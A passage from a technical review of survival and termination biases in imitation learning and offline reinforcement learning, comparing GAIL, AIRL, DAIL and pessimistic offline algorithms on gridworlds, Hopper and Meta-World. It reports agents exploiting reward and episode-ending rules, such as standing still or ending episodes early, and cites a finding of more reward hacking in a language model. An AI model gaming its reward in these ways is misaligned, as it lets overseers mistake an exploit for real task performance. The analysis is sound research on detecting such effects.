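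For the constant negative reward in GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 0.25 in their text but 0.38 in their table. They explain the 0.25 by saying that the agent opens the nearest door, which is red one time in four. If the true rate were one quarter, 60 independent trials would give 0.38 or higher less than 2% of the time, but these trials are not fully independent because only three trained policies produced them. The discrepancy might arise because the text refers to a plot of success during training and the table to the finished policies. Both rates are far below the trained reward's 0.93, so the comparison holds either way.

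DistShift fits the theory less well. A constant penalty should send the agent to the closer exit, and a policy that always chose the lava would never succeed, yet the agents reached the goal in 65% of trials. Jena and colleagues do not explain this. The layout of the room could be the cause, or training may have stopped before the agents learned the best policy. The discriminator added 20 percentage points here, its smallest contribution in the three tasks with a wrong way to finish.

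Three seeds are few for any of these comparisons. Jena and colleagues calculate the spread of their results across all trajectories, which shows how much individual episodes vary but not how much the three policies differ. A success rate of 0.65 could mean that every policy succeeds about two times in three, or that two policies nearly always succeed and one always fails.

### What episode length adds

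Jena and colleagues also plotted average episode lengths, which help explain the success rates. With the positive reward, episodes always ran to the time limit in all five gridworlds, although the expert needed about ten steps. This is more direct evidence of survival bias than a success rate of zero, which could have many causes.

Termination bias is harder to spot, because short episodes look efficient. In GoToDoor, agents trained on log D finished sooner on average than agents trained on AIRL's reward, but they also succeeded less often. Jena and colleagues attribute the difference to termination bias, explaining that the AIRL agents took longer because they completed the task. Episode length is therefore useful only alongside success rate, since an agent that finishes faster than the expert has either found a better route or ended the episode without completing the task.

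Averages can mislead here too. If half the episodes last 10 steps and half last 1,000, the mean is 505, a length that never occurred. A histogram of episode lengths avoids this problem, as do separate counts of the episodes that ended in success, in failure and at the time limit.

On Hopper, a motionless robot can last as long as an expert, while one that hops well and then falls has a shorter episode. Episode length and distance travelled together distinguish all three.

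### When the rule for ending an episode describes the task

A constant reward can also produce skilled behaviour if the episode-ending rule is demanding enough. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated human body with 22 muscles. Their method uses no demonstrations or discriminator. The reward is 1 minus a measure of muscular effort, and acceptable walking must stay within limits on forward speed, the force of each foot on the ground, strain on the joints and the number of active muscles.

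When the body breaks a limit, the simulation continues, but the agent's credit for that step and every later one is multiplied by α = exp(−0.2 × c), where c is the total size of the violations at that step. Milosevic and colleagues treat α as the probability of surviving the step. Their survival score is a discounted average of the probability of having survived so far, and equals 1 if the body never breaks a limit.

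They then trained two agents that differed only in what the policy maximised. One policy maximised the full reward, and the other maximised survival alone, which amounts to a constant reward of 1. They averaged the results over three seeds and the last 5 million of 100 million training steps.

| | Full reward | Survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival score | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
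| Size of violations per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |
| Episode length (maximum 1,000) | 922 | 935 |

The agent that maximised only survival got 97% of the other agent's task reward, and its violations were about a third larger. Both differences exceed the variation between seeds. The differences in survival and episode length are within that variation, so maximising survival directly did not measurably increase survival.

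On Hopper, a similar result would suggest that the robot was standing still. Here standing still would be a poor way to survive, because one of the limits is a minimum speed of 1.085 metres per second. A motionless body breaks it by the full amount at every step, so c is at least 1 and α at most 0.819. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, its survival score would be at most

0.01 × 0.819/(1 − 0.99 × 0.819) ≈ 0.04

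compared with 0.68 for the survival-only agent. The constant reward worked because the researchers had written much of the description of walking into the limits. They note that without those limits the best low-effort behaviour would be not to walk at all.

Milosevic and colleagues present the test as a check on one body model, and do not claim that either agent survives as well as possible. The test uses no learned reward, so it is not direct evidence about GAIL or AIRL. It is relevant to the frozen-discriminator ablation because it shows that a constant reward removes only the information in the reward, and leaves any information in the rule for ending episodes.

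### Why a strong constant baseline does not settle the matter

Kostrikov and colleagues conclude from their example and their Hopper result that good performance is hard to attribute to GAIL's learned reward, since the agent can often solve a task as long as the reward is positive. This makes good performance weaker evidence of imitation, but it does not show that GAIL ignored its demonstrations. On Hopper, GAIL matched the expert at around 3,600 points, and at most 1,000 of those points can come from surviving. The rest require moving forward, which a constant reward gives the agent no reason to do.

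The full method may have used its demonstrations even when the two scores are equal. In Empty, an agent trained on log D could have learned a reward that correctly favours the goal, but it would behave just like an agent that went to the goal only because getting there ended the negative rewards. Comparing occupancy measures might not distinguish them either, because both agents and the expert may take the same shortest route.

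A more direct test is to change the demonstrations. In GoToDoor, a researcher could record an expert opening the blue door instead of the red one, then retrain the agent. If the agent switches to the blue door, the demonstrations are guiding it, but if it keeps opening the nearest door, it is following the incentive to finish. Researchers have run similar checks with deliberately wrong rewards for agents that learn only from recorded data, and with length-only rewards for language models.

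Subtracting the constant reward's score from the full method's score does not isolate what the learning contributed, because the incentives to survive and to imitate can depend on each other. In *Learning to Locomote*, the walker needed some survival bonus to discover a basic gait, although the evaluation gave no credit for surviving. A positive learned reward could likewise keep the robot upright long enough for the discriminator's scoring of its movements to affect what it learns. Removing the survival bias might then lower the score by much more than the robot scores when trained on the constant reward alone.

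A similar problem arises when an agent trained with a survival reward ends up standing still. *HuMBLE* trained one version of its humanoid controller directly on a reward for following human motion plus a constant for surviving. When it should have sidestepped, the robot took a few steps and then stood nearly still. This looks like survival bias, but the constant cannot be the whole explanation, because a "teacher" controller trained on the same reward learned the motions in the dataset. Unlike the failed version, the teacher could observe the full reference motion. Retraining the failed version without the survival term would show whether that term played a part.

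Replacing that whole reward with its constant would still leave human data in training. Each episode starts from a slightly altered pose from the recordings and ends early if the robot strays too far from the reference motion. An agent rewarded only for surviving would therefore still have to follow the recording closely enough to keep the episode going. A researcher has to check the starting states, any pretraining and the termination rule, as well as the reward, before describing such a run as "without demonstrations".

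## Changing how episodes end to separate imitation from survival

Retraining with a constant reward removes the information in the reward but keeps the rule for ending episodes. A researcher can instead keep the learned reward and change how episodes end. If every episode lasts equally long, the agent cannot raise its return by surviving or by finishing early, so any expert-like behaviour must have another source, most likely the demonstrations.

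### The information in an ending

In CartPole, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. An imitation learner never sees the task's official reward, but it experiences these endings, which mark the states the designer regards as failures. The learner therefore only needs to find the right sign for its reward, as in MountainCar. A learner that ignored its demonstrations and chose the sign at random would have the right incentive half the time.

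Simulators can reveal other information about the task. amy12xx points out that Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, flags episodes that a time limit cut off, and that some robotics environments record whether the agent reached its goal. Training code that uses these fields may give the agent information that is in neither the demonstrations nor the learned reward.

The blogger made a reward without demonstrations by deleting the part of the discriminator's training objective that uses expert data. Agents trained with this reward solved the simple gridworlds and also learned to solve 3D mazes from images. A version of GAIL that used the demonstrations failed on the same tasks, perhaps because trying to match the expert interfered with the incentive to finish. However, several fixed constant rewards also failed in this set-up, and the blogger could not explain why. The discriminator was still training,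 so it may have lowered its output most for the states it received most often, which would have given the agent a small bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

A learned reward can also become constant by accident. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that when a discriminator separates expert from learner perfectly, the agent receives nearly the same reward whatever it does. The agent can then learn only from how episodes end, and its score on a task such as Hopper might keep rising.

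Researchers still use tasks with informative endings. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) includes CartPole with its usual ending rule and a maximum score of 200. The score measures how long the pole stays up, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent learned to imitate or just to survive. The paper also uses HalfCheetah, where a good result is better evidence of imitation because episodes have a fixed length.

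### Two tasks that differ only in a sign

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the three-state example, in which the agent can finish or keep going back, into two tests with a ten-step limit. In EarlyTerm+, every step has a true reward of +1, so the expert moves back and forth until time runs out and scores 10. In EarlyTerm−, every step has a true reward of −1, so the expert finishes after two steps and scores −2.

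The learner sees neither reward, so only the demonstrations distinguish the two tasks. A method that imitates should stay in one and leave in the other, while a method with a strong reward bias does the same thing in both.

Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 random seeds and 500,000 training steps each. The versions from the open-source imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The version in the code released for AIRL did the opposite. Testing on only one of the tasks would have made at least one implementation look perfect and another look broken.

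A random policy lasts 3.9 steps on average, so leaving at once is closer to random behaviour than never leaving is. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1, never leaving scores −3.3 in EarlyTerm−, while leaving at once scores −0.3 in EarlyTerm+. Averaging the two scores would therefore penalise survival bias far more than termination bias.

Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward by comparing pairs of short clips. The implementation used clips of equal length and ignored whether the episode had ended. Since every step in these tasks has the same true reward, the comparisons contained no information, and the learned reward kept its random starting values throughout training. Depending on the seed, some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

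Three states are too few to show that a method works on harder tasks, but the pair is useful because it takes little compute to run and a failure is easy to interpret.

### The absorbing-state comparison

Orsini and colleagues found the bias on standard benchmarks. Five of their ten tasks had variable-length episodes: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and a robot hand that turns a pen. Those episodes end early if the robot falls or drops the pen, so longer episodes correlate with better behaviour.

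Their 500,000 agents differed in more than 50 randomly varied design choices. One was whether to give the absorbing state a learned reward instead of zero, a correction that Kostrikov and colleagues had introduced. For each reward formula, they then took the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from trying 13 random configurations. Each score was the true return averaged over all of training, so agents that learned faster scored higher.

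The correction eliminated the large lead that −log(1 − D) had over the other formulas on the five variable-length tasks. Orsini and colleagues conclude that the learning had been "driven to a large extent by the reward bias" and not by imitation.

The result is strong evidence about how the formulas rank, because the lead depended on how the code treated endings and held up across many other settings. It is weaker evidence about how much any one agent learned from its demonstrations. If two formulas score differently only when the bias is present, the bias explains the difference, but both agents may still have learned a good deal from the expert. The comparison also shows survival bias only where it helps, because episodes in all five tasks end when the agent fails.

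With the correction, AIRL's reward did best on every task that used demonstrations from a trained agent, and log D did almost as well. On two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail, −log(1 − D) did best. Survival bias cannot explain that result, because the agent's episodes on those tasks always lasted 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect the cause is the divergence behind each reward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind −log(1 − D) has an upper limit, so the penalty for failing to match a human exactly is limited, while the reverse KL behind AIRL's reward can penalise the mismatch without limit.

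### The fixed-horizon rule

The imitation library enforces the stricter solution by default, stopping with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its preference-based method on a task with a variable horizon. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, a related method in which the expert labels states the learner visits, because both learn from individual steps.

Users can override the error by setting allow_variable_horizon=True. The documentation lists three cases where this may be appropriate: studying the bias itself, checking that code runs, and tasks whose ending rule is trivial compared with the behaviour. An example of the third is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube, with the episode ending if it falls over. Researchers who use the override for such a task should disclose the ending rule prominently, according to the documentation.

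According to the documentation, the absorbing-state correction lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally rather than removing it. The correction adds an input that marks whether the episode has ended. In Hopper, an expert that rarely falls is rarely in the absorbing state, while a beginner is there most of the time, so the discriminator can distinguish them from that input alone. The agent then learns to stay upright even if the discriminator cannot distinguish good hopping from bad. Part of what the agent learns therefore still comes from the designer's definition of a fall, which sets limits on height and lean.

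Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, make the related objection that the correction needs extra information from the environment, such as the time limit, to recognise an early ending. For the same reason, they switched off early termination in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad and a crash normally ends the episode.

GAIL can still imitate when the endings give nothing away. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, the paper that presents the library, report benchmarks on versions of the standard robots whose episodes continue after a fall. The averages cover five seeds with about 50 episodes each:

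| Task | Random | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −60 | 2,631 | 2,671 | 2,675 | 2,243 |
| Walker | −22 | 2,673 | 2,643 | 722 | 2,512 |
| Ant | −356 | 2,408 | 2,126 | −110 | 1,953 |

On Hopper, at most 1,000 of GAIL's 2,671 points can come from staying healthy. The other 1,671 or more correspond to about 13 metres of forward travel, and the agent's only reason to move forward was that the learned reward favoured it. GAIL's earlier scores on the variable-length version could therefore have come from imitation, though this result does not prove that they did.

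Termination bias cannot explain AIRL's poor results on Walker and Ant in the table, because no episode could end early. Gleave and colleagues note that the original AIRL experiments used a custom ant and did not include Walker, so the method may not work well on these two.

### Converting a task to a fixed length

Changing one setting gives Hopper fixed-length episodes. The simulation then continues after a fall until the 1,000 steps are over, whether or not the robot gets up. Seals, a companion to the imitation package, provides such versions of several common tasks. Its CartPole always marks the episode as still running and returns no additional information.

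In tasks with a goal, it is unclear what an agent should do if the episode continues after it reaches the goal, as amy12xx observes. The demonstrations have to cover this period, for example by showing the expert waiting at the goal. Otherwise, the learner will have nothing to match for the rest of the episode.

Orsini and colleagues encountered this mismatch in their human data. The demonstrator could stop whenever the job seemed done, and some recordings ran past 200 steps, while the agent always had exactly 200. The agent may therefore have had to make similar movements at a different speed. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is why the discriminator worked better on these tasks when it saw only states, not actions.

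A fixed time limit can also change behaviour near the end of an episode. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent that could observe the time remaining, and it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance. If the task is meant to continue indefinitely, the code should treat the limit as a truncation and the agent should not observe the time remaining.

A fixed episode length does not guarantee imitation either. In the Lunar Lander experiment, GAIL's spacecraft sometimes hovered near the pad instead of landing, even with early termination switched off. If landing did not end the episode either, hovering could not have gained the agent extra steps. The discriminator may have scored hovering about as highly as resting on the pad, which would be a fault in the learned reward rather than survival bias.

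Another option is to test the same method on tasks that can end early and on tasks of fixed length. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) uses OpenAI Gym, where a fall ends the episode, and the DeepMind Control suite, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. A method that does well on both is unlikely to depend on endings alone. A drop in performance from one suite to the other is harder to interpret, because DeepMind Control also starts its robots in more varied positions and scales its rewards differently.

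A researcher can also add a measure on which a learner cannot score well just by surviving. *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions* (2025) uses demonstrations of exactly 300 steps and reports both the return and the largest gap between the learner's path and the expert's. A robot that stood still on Hopper would collect its survival points but fall further behind the expert at every step.

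### The case for variable horizons

The documentation for the imitation library acknowledges that ending episodes early makes training faster. An agent early in training on Hopper that falls after 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode spends the remaining 95% of the episode on the ground, where few of its actions matter. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system that trains simulated animals to follow recorded movement, ends episodes early to keep these unrecoverable states out of the training data.

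In work of this kind, the ending rule often comes straight from the demonstrations. In *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), an episode ends if the simulated body strays more than 0.1 metres from the recorded position, turns more than 60 degrees away from the recorded orientation, or differs too much in pose. Each tracking term in the reward has the form

r = w · exp(−½(e/σ)²)

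where e is the tracking error, σ sets how much error is tolerable and w is a weight. With positive weights, every term is positive, so the agent gains by staying close enough to the recording to keep the episode going.

Rules like these can be too strict. *Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (2026) trains a model of the human body with simulated muscles, and the model cannot match the recorded movements exactly. A strict limit on absolute position would end episodes in which the body was moving realistically, so the main rule for ending episodes uses relative positions. The reward also cannot fall below zero, which removes any incentive to end an episode to escape penalties.

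The survival incentive in these systems is deliberate, and readers can see it and ask for a run without it. *HuMBLE*, for example, lists its survival constant as a separate term and keeps it when the robot moves from copying human motion to following commands.

Some real tasks also end when they go wrong. A walking robot that falls may break, and a training method that ignored this would leave out part of the problem. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) treats failure as a one-bit signal in a method that learns to reach goals without a hand-written reward, by predicting which states tend to follow which actions. Standard versions use only the futures the agent experienced. If half the attempts at a risky shortcut end in a crash, those attempts contribute no later states, so the other half can make the shortcut look better than it is. The correction weights each prediction by the share of the future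 not cut off by failure. It improved both survival and goal-reaching on navigation and locomotion tasks where failure is common.

The ending is a legitimate input there because the method is meant to learn from failure and the paper says so. Using it becomes a problem when a researcher attributes the result to demonstrations. A practical compromise would be to train with early endings and also report a fixed-length run, or at least a run with a constant reward and the same endings.

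### A recent case: DAIL

Chirra and colleagues' method, Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), uses a reward formula found by automated search. They ran the search on a small version of Space Invaders, where an episode ends when the game is over, and used GPT-4.1-mini to evaluate 200 candidates in about three hours. Each candidate's score was the Wasserstein distance between the agent's state-action pairs and the expert's, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other.

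On that game, DAIL's distance was 20% lower than that of GAIL, the best of the starting formulas, and its normalised return was 12.5% higher. Distance measures imitation better than return alone because it compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's. But the search chose DAIL for its low distance on this same game, so the 20% difference partly reflects selection. The tests on other tasks compare returns.

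A lower distance could also come partly from surviving longer. An agent that loses early never reaches the later stages of the game, so one that merely stays alive may visit more of the expert's states. DAIL's reward is never negative, so it favours staying alive.

The other formulas that did well in the searches have the same property. Chirra and colleagues list the best five from each of three searches, two on Space Invaders and one on Breakout. Thirteen of the fifteen are never negative, and the other two go no lower than about −0.03. The search started from four formulas, two of which, AIRL's and log D, tend to be negative on the learner's steps, so it could have led to negative rewards instead. Positive rewards may have done better because they kept the agents alive.

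Results on the other tasks point in the same direction. For the robots, Chirra and colleagues fixed every episode at 1,000 steps. They did not do this for the games because it "significantly degraded performance". The table gives returns for DAIL and three formulas derived from other divergences, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1:

| Reward | Asterix (game) | Breakout (game) | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher | Walker2d |
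|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Squared Hellinger | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Pearson | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Total variation | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The squared Hellinger reward nearly matches DAIL on most of the robots and beats it on two, but on both games it does no better than a random policy. If u is again a pair's share of the expert's steps divided by its share of the learner's, this reward is √u − 1. Its average over the learner's steps cannot be above zero, for the same reason as AIRL's. The average of the Pearson reward, 2(1 − 1/u), cannot be above zero either. The total-variation reward is −½ for any pair that the learner visits more often than the expert. If the logits are mostly below zero, most of the pairs get this reward.

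Termination bias would therefore explain why all three fail on the games and mostly work on the robots. Chirra and colleagues give the same explanation for the poor results of AIRL's reward and log D on the games. The games also differ from the robots in other ways, including their actions and training settings, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

DAIL may also imitate better than GAIL for reasons unrelated to survival. Its reward for poor imitation is close to zero, unlike GAIL's, so an agent gains little by surviving while imitating poorly. The robot results support an advantage beyond survival, since survival cannot raise the return there and DAIL still had a higher average than the older formulas. However, its median was slightly below AIRL's.

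Even so, a perfect imitator would score about 1 on Hopper. An agent that scores 1.65 is probably not doing what the expert does, unless the ten demonstrations, which Chirra and colleagues selected for success, were much better than the expert's average.

The missing experiment is to train an agent on the games, with their normal endings, using a constant reward. Setting that reward to 0.25, the value of DAIL's formula at D = ½, would show how close to the expert an agent gets when it is rewarded only for surviving. If that agent's Wasserstein distance were close to GAIL's or DAIL's, the 20% improvement would be weak evidence of imitation. If it were much larger, the discriminator must have contributed something beyond a reward for survival.

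Chirra and colleagues also don't report any run on the games with a learned reward for the absorbing state, or give figures for the fixed-length runs that did worse. Those figures would be useful because the drop has at least two possible causes. The agents may have relied on the endings to learn, or the longer episodes may have filled the training data with steps where the agent's actions didn't matter. Running ordinary reinforcement learning with the games' true scores at the same fixed length would help separate these causes. If that agent also did badly, the longer episodes would be the more likely cause.

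## Survival incentives when the agent learns only from recorded data

The agents discussed so far learned by acting in their environment, and their incentive to survive came from the reward's sign or from how episodes ended. An agent that learns only from recordings can get such an incentive from its learning algorithm, even if every reward is zero. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. By survival they mean staying among the states and actions that the recordings cover, which is not always the same as prolonging an episode.

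### How pessimism creates the incentive

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the algorithm overrates an action that is not in the data, the policy will choose it, and because the agent cannot try the action during training, no experience will correct the error.

Many offline algorithms lower their reward estimates for choices with little data, which is called pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains it with a single choice between several options. Suppose one option had an average reward of 0.8 over 1,000 tries and another had an average of 1.0 over two tries, which may have been luck. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average. If the margin is 1/√n for n tries, the adjusted estimates are 0.77 and 0.29, so the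 algorithm picks the first option.

In a task with many steps, low estimates spread backwards. Suppose that every recorded reward is zero, γ is 0.99, and the algorithm gives a value of −100 to any action missing from the data:

1. A policy that never leaves the data has a value of zero.
2. A state in which nobody recorded an action is worth −100.
3. A state that leads only there is worth −99 one step earlier and −90.4 ten steps earlier, because bootstrapping passes the low value back.
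4. The policy therefore avoids recorded actions that lead to such a state, if the data contain another route.

If someone cuts a recording short, its last state has no recorded action, so a pessimistic learner penalises the trajectory that leads there. Behavioural cloning does not avoid such trajectories, because it copies each action without considering where it leads.

With other rewards, the pessimism has to be stronger. If recorded rewards can be as low as −1, staying in the data forever could give a return of −100, so leaving must be assigned a lower value. Li and colleagues therefore allowed values as low as −200 in two of their algorithms.

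### A gridworld with a key and lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect on a small grid where an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The true reward is +1 for the key, −1 for lava and −0.01 for any other move. An episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key stays there.

In 100 of the 500 recorded episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it touches the lava and the recording stops. Behavioural cloning copies the more common behaviour, goes to the lava and scores −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI scores 0.92, the best possible, whether the recorded rewards are the true ones, all zero, random or negated.

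In the zero-reward case, PEVI chooses the key without any information that keys are good. It works backwards from the last step and, at each step, gives a minimum value to any state without a recorded action. This minimum is −1 if we leave out PEVI's extra penalty for rarely recorded actions, which a predictable world does not need. The lava recordings stop early, so the lava route is worth −1. The recordings that reach the key continue to step 20, so that route is worth zero.

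That information came from whoever decided when to stop recording. If the recordings had stopped at the key and continued after the lava, the same calculation would send the agent to the lava.

### The constrained problem behind the result

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect solves a constrained problem, although nobody wrote the constraint into it:

maximise the return under the recorded reward r̃, subject to C(π) ≤ 0

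Here C(π) is the expected discounted number of steps on which policy π takes a state-action pair outside the data. The proof relies on the recordings containing no information about rewards outside them. A pessimistic algorithm tries to do well under every reward function that fits the recordings. One such function subtracts a large penalty λ for each step outside the data, so a policy must stay inside the data to do well under it.

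The main theorem assumes that the data cover everything the best policy does, that the algorithm is pessimistic enough, and that the data have a positive bias. Training on any reward from a given class then produces a policy that is nearly optimal under the true reward and rarely leaves the data, even if the class excludes the true reward.

Data are positively biased if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, for any reward in the class, also does well on the true reward. This definition contains much of the theorem's conclusion, so the practical question is when data have the property. Li and colleagues identify two main cases:

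- The data come from an optimal policy, so the only way to stay within them is to behave optimally.
- The data have a length bias, meaning that policies able to stay in the data for longer are also better. This can happen when a supervisor stops each recording before a mistake becomes serious.

Good demonstrations do not guarantee a positive bias. If an expert occasionally takes a very bad action, the data will include it, and a wrong reward can then lead the agent to prefer it. Behavioural cloning would copy that action only as often as the expert took it.

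### Training on zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training about 16,000 agents. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or their negatives. Two of their five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. IQL and CQL are popular offline algorithms, and the Decision Transformer predicts actions from recent steps and a target return.

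Fifteen datasets came from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, and covered Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained policy, and a "medium-replay" dataset contains what the agent did while training towards that level. The table gives ATAC's average scores over ten seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100:

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
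|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper's medium data, agents trained with each of the three wrong rewards outperformed those trained with the true one. The negated reward penalises both staying upright and moving forward, yet the robot trained with it stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 under the true reward. In these data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length.

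An agent that learns to survive does not always learn the task. On D4RL's scale for Hopper, a score of 0 is about −20 points and a score of 100 is about 3,234. PSPI with negated rewards scored 31.0 on the medium-replay data and never fell. That is about 990 points over 1,000 steps, which is what a robot earns by standing still. ATAC with negated rewards scored 30.5 on the random data, or about 970 points over 959 steps. It beat ATAC with the true reward on that data only because the robot learned not to fall. The zero-reward agent on the medium data, however, scored about 3,040 points, which requires travelling some 16 metres.

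The difference probably comes from the recordings. The medium data come from a single policy that hops, so a robot that stays within them has to hop. The replay data come from many policies and, as Li and colleagues point out, offer several ways to stay upright, so the reward has to determine which one the robot learns.

HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so its data have no length bias. On the medium-expert data, agents trained with the wrong rewards scored lower than behavioural cloning. But on the expert data they scored within two points of agents trained with the true reward, because staying within the recorded data meant copying the expert. So even when episode length is fixed, an offline agent's score may not depend on its reward.

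For Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls when they used wrong rewards, which complicates the comparison. Otherwise a fall would have counted as a legitimate way to stay in the data. The deletion gives the agent information about the task, and it affects some algorithms more than others. On Walker2d's medium data with the true reward, CQL scored 81.4 with the falls included and 2.1 with them deleted. It scored 2.0 with zero rewards and the falls deleted, so its low score there doesn't show that it depends strongly on the reward. With the true reward, ATAC and PSPI did about as well with or without the falls.

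The researchers also tuned up to four settings separately for each dataset and reward, chose the best by true score, and then ran new seeds. The agents trained on wrong rewards therefore benefited indirectly from the true reward. A cleaner test would treat falls identically in every run and fix the settings in advance.

Pessimism does not explain all of the robustness either. The Decision Transformer has no pessimism setting and does not explicitly maximise returns, yet it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on Hopper's medium data with every reward.

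### Tasks where the agent should finish

Li and colleagues also used 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, where a good policy finishes quickly. Each dataset had 10 trajectories from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it. Success ended an episode with a termination signal, which the algorithms treat as staying in a safe state forever. Failed episodes timed out after 500 steps.

ATAC inserted a peg in 92% of trials with negated rewards and 82% with the true reward, while behavioural cloning succeeded in 58%. In a task that involved inserting the robot's hand, ATAC succeeded in 61% of trials with negated rewards, 36% with zero rewards and 80% with the true reward.

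The negated rewards gave a failing agent up to one point per step, so the penalty for running out of time had to outweigh those points even after being discounted over 500 steps. At the discount factor used here, γ = 0.998, the lowest value the algorithm could assign was −1,000. Discounted over 500 steps, that is about −367, which outweighs the maximum of about 316 that a failing trajectory could accumulate. At γ = 0.99, the equivalent penalty would shrink to about −1.3, against a possible total of 99, and the agent would have no incentive to finish.

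The researchers partly created this bias themselves by adding the termination signal. They note that every trajectory in the original Meta-World lasts 500 steps, so its data generally don't have this bias.

### Pessimism as a safeguard

Li and colleagues see the effect as a source of robustness. An offline agent can do well if its reward is correct or its data have a positive bias, whereas an agent that explores depends entirely on its reward. Designers could therefore train agents for tasks whose rewards are hard to specify, and would not need examples of harm. A medical system, for instance, could learn from acceptable treatments alone.

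Researchers tested the safety claim on SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that assign costs to unsafe behaviour. They deleted every recorded step with a cost and ran ATAC unchanged on the remaining data. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of 16 datasets, while the best specialised method for each dataset did so on 7. However, on the four tasks that involve circling, ATAC's costs were roughly three to six times the limit, so deleting unsafe steps was not a reliable safeguard.

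The protection may also weaken if the agent later learns by interacting. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found more reward hacking in a language model after more conservative offline training. This is weak evidence because they compared only three settings of one model, and the gap they used to measure hacking was negative for most of training.

### Checking whether a benchmark needs its reward

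The same robustness is a problem for anyone evaluating a learned reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, independently found that agents often do as well on D4RL without the true rewards. On Hopper's medium data, an algorithm called AWR scored 1,152 with true rewards and 1,193 when every reward was the dataset's average. In a medium-sized maze, it scored 134.6 with true rewards but only 34.5 with zeros, below a random policy's 44.8. The maze recordings contain journeys to many places, so only the reward identifies the right destination.

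Shin and colleagues show that AWR becomes behavioural cloning when all rewards are zero, so some of these results come from copying rather than an incentive to survive. The benchmark does not test the reward in either case. Shin and colleagues kept only tasks where replacing the reward removed at least a fifth of the possible improvement, though with three seeds per result, the choice of tasks near that cutoff is uncertain.

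Li and colleagues propose using the wrong-reward scores to measure data bias. If J* is the best achievable score and J_min the lowest of the three wrong-reward scores, the estimate is

J*/(J* − J_min)

and is infinite if J_min reaches J*. Taking J* as 100, ATAC's scores give about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data: CQL's scores on the same Hopper data give 1.6. It also requires the true score, so it can help researchers choose a benchmark but not assess a task whose true reward nobody knows.

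*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the survival instinct as its reason for using Meta-World datasets from which agents cannot learn with random or constant rewards. Its main datasets came from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which recorded agents during training until they succeeded about half the time. Agents trained on Li and colleagues' scripted recordings from the same benchmark often did not need the true reward, so researchers have to check each dataset and not just the task.

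For every task, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores with its learned reward, with true rewards, and with all rewards set to zero. On most tasks, the learned reward's score falls between the zero-reward score and the true-reward score. This comparison is the offline counterpart of freezing the discriminator when an agent interacts with its environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separating the effect of changing the reward from the effect of keeping the policy close to the data, and testing how results depend on what the data cover.

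### When the data favour the wrong behaviour

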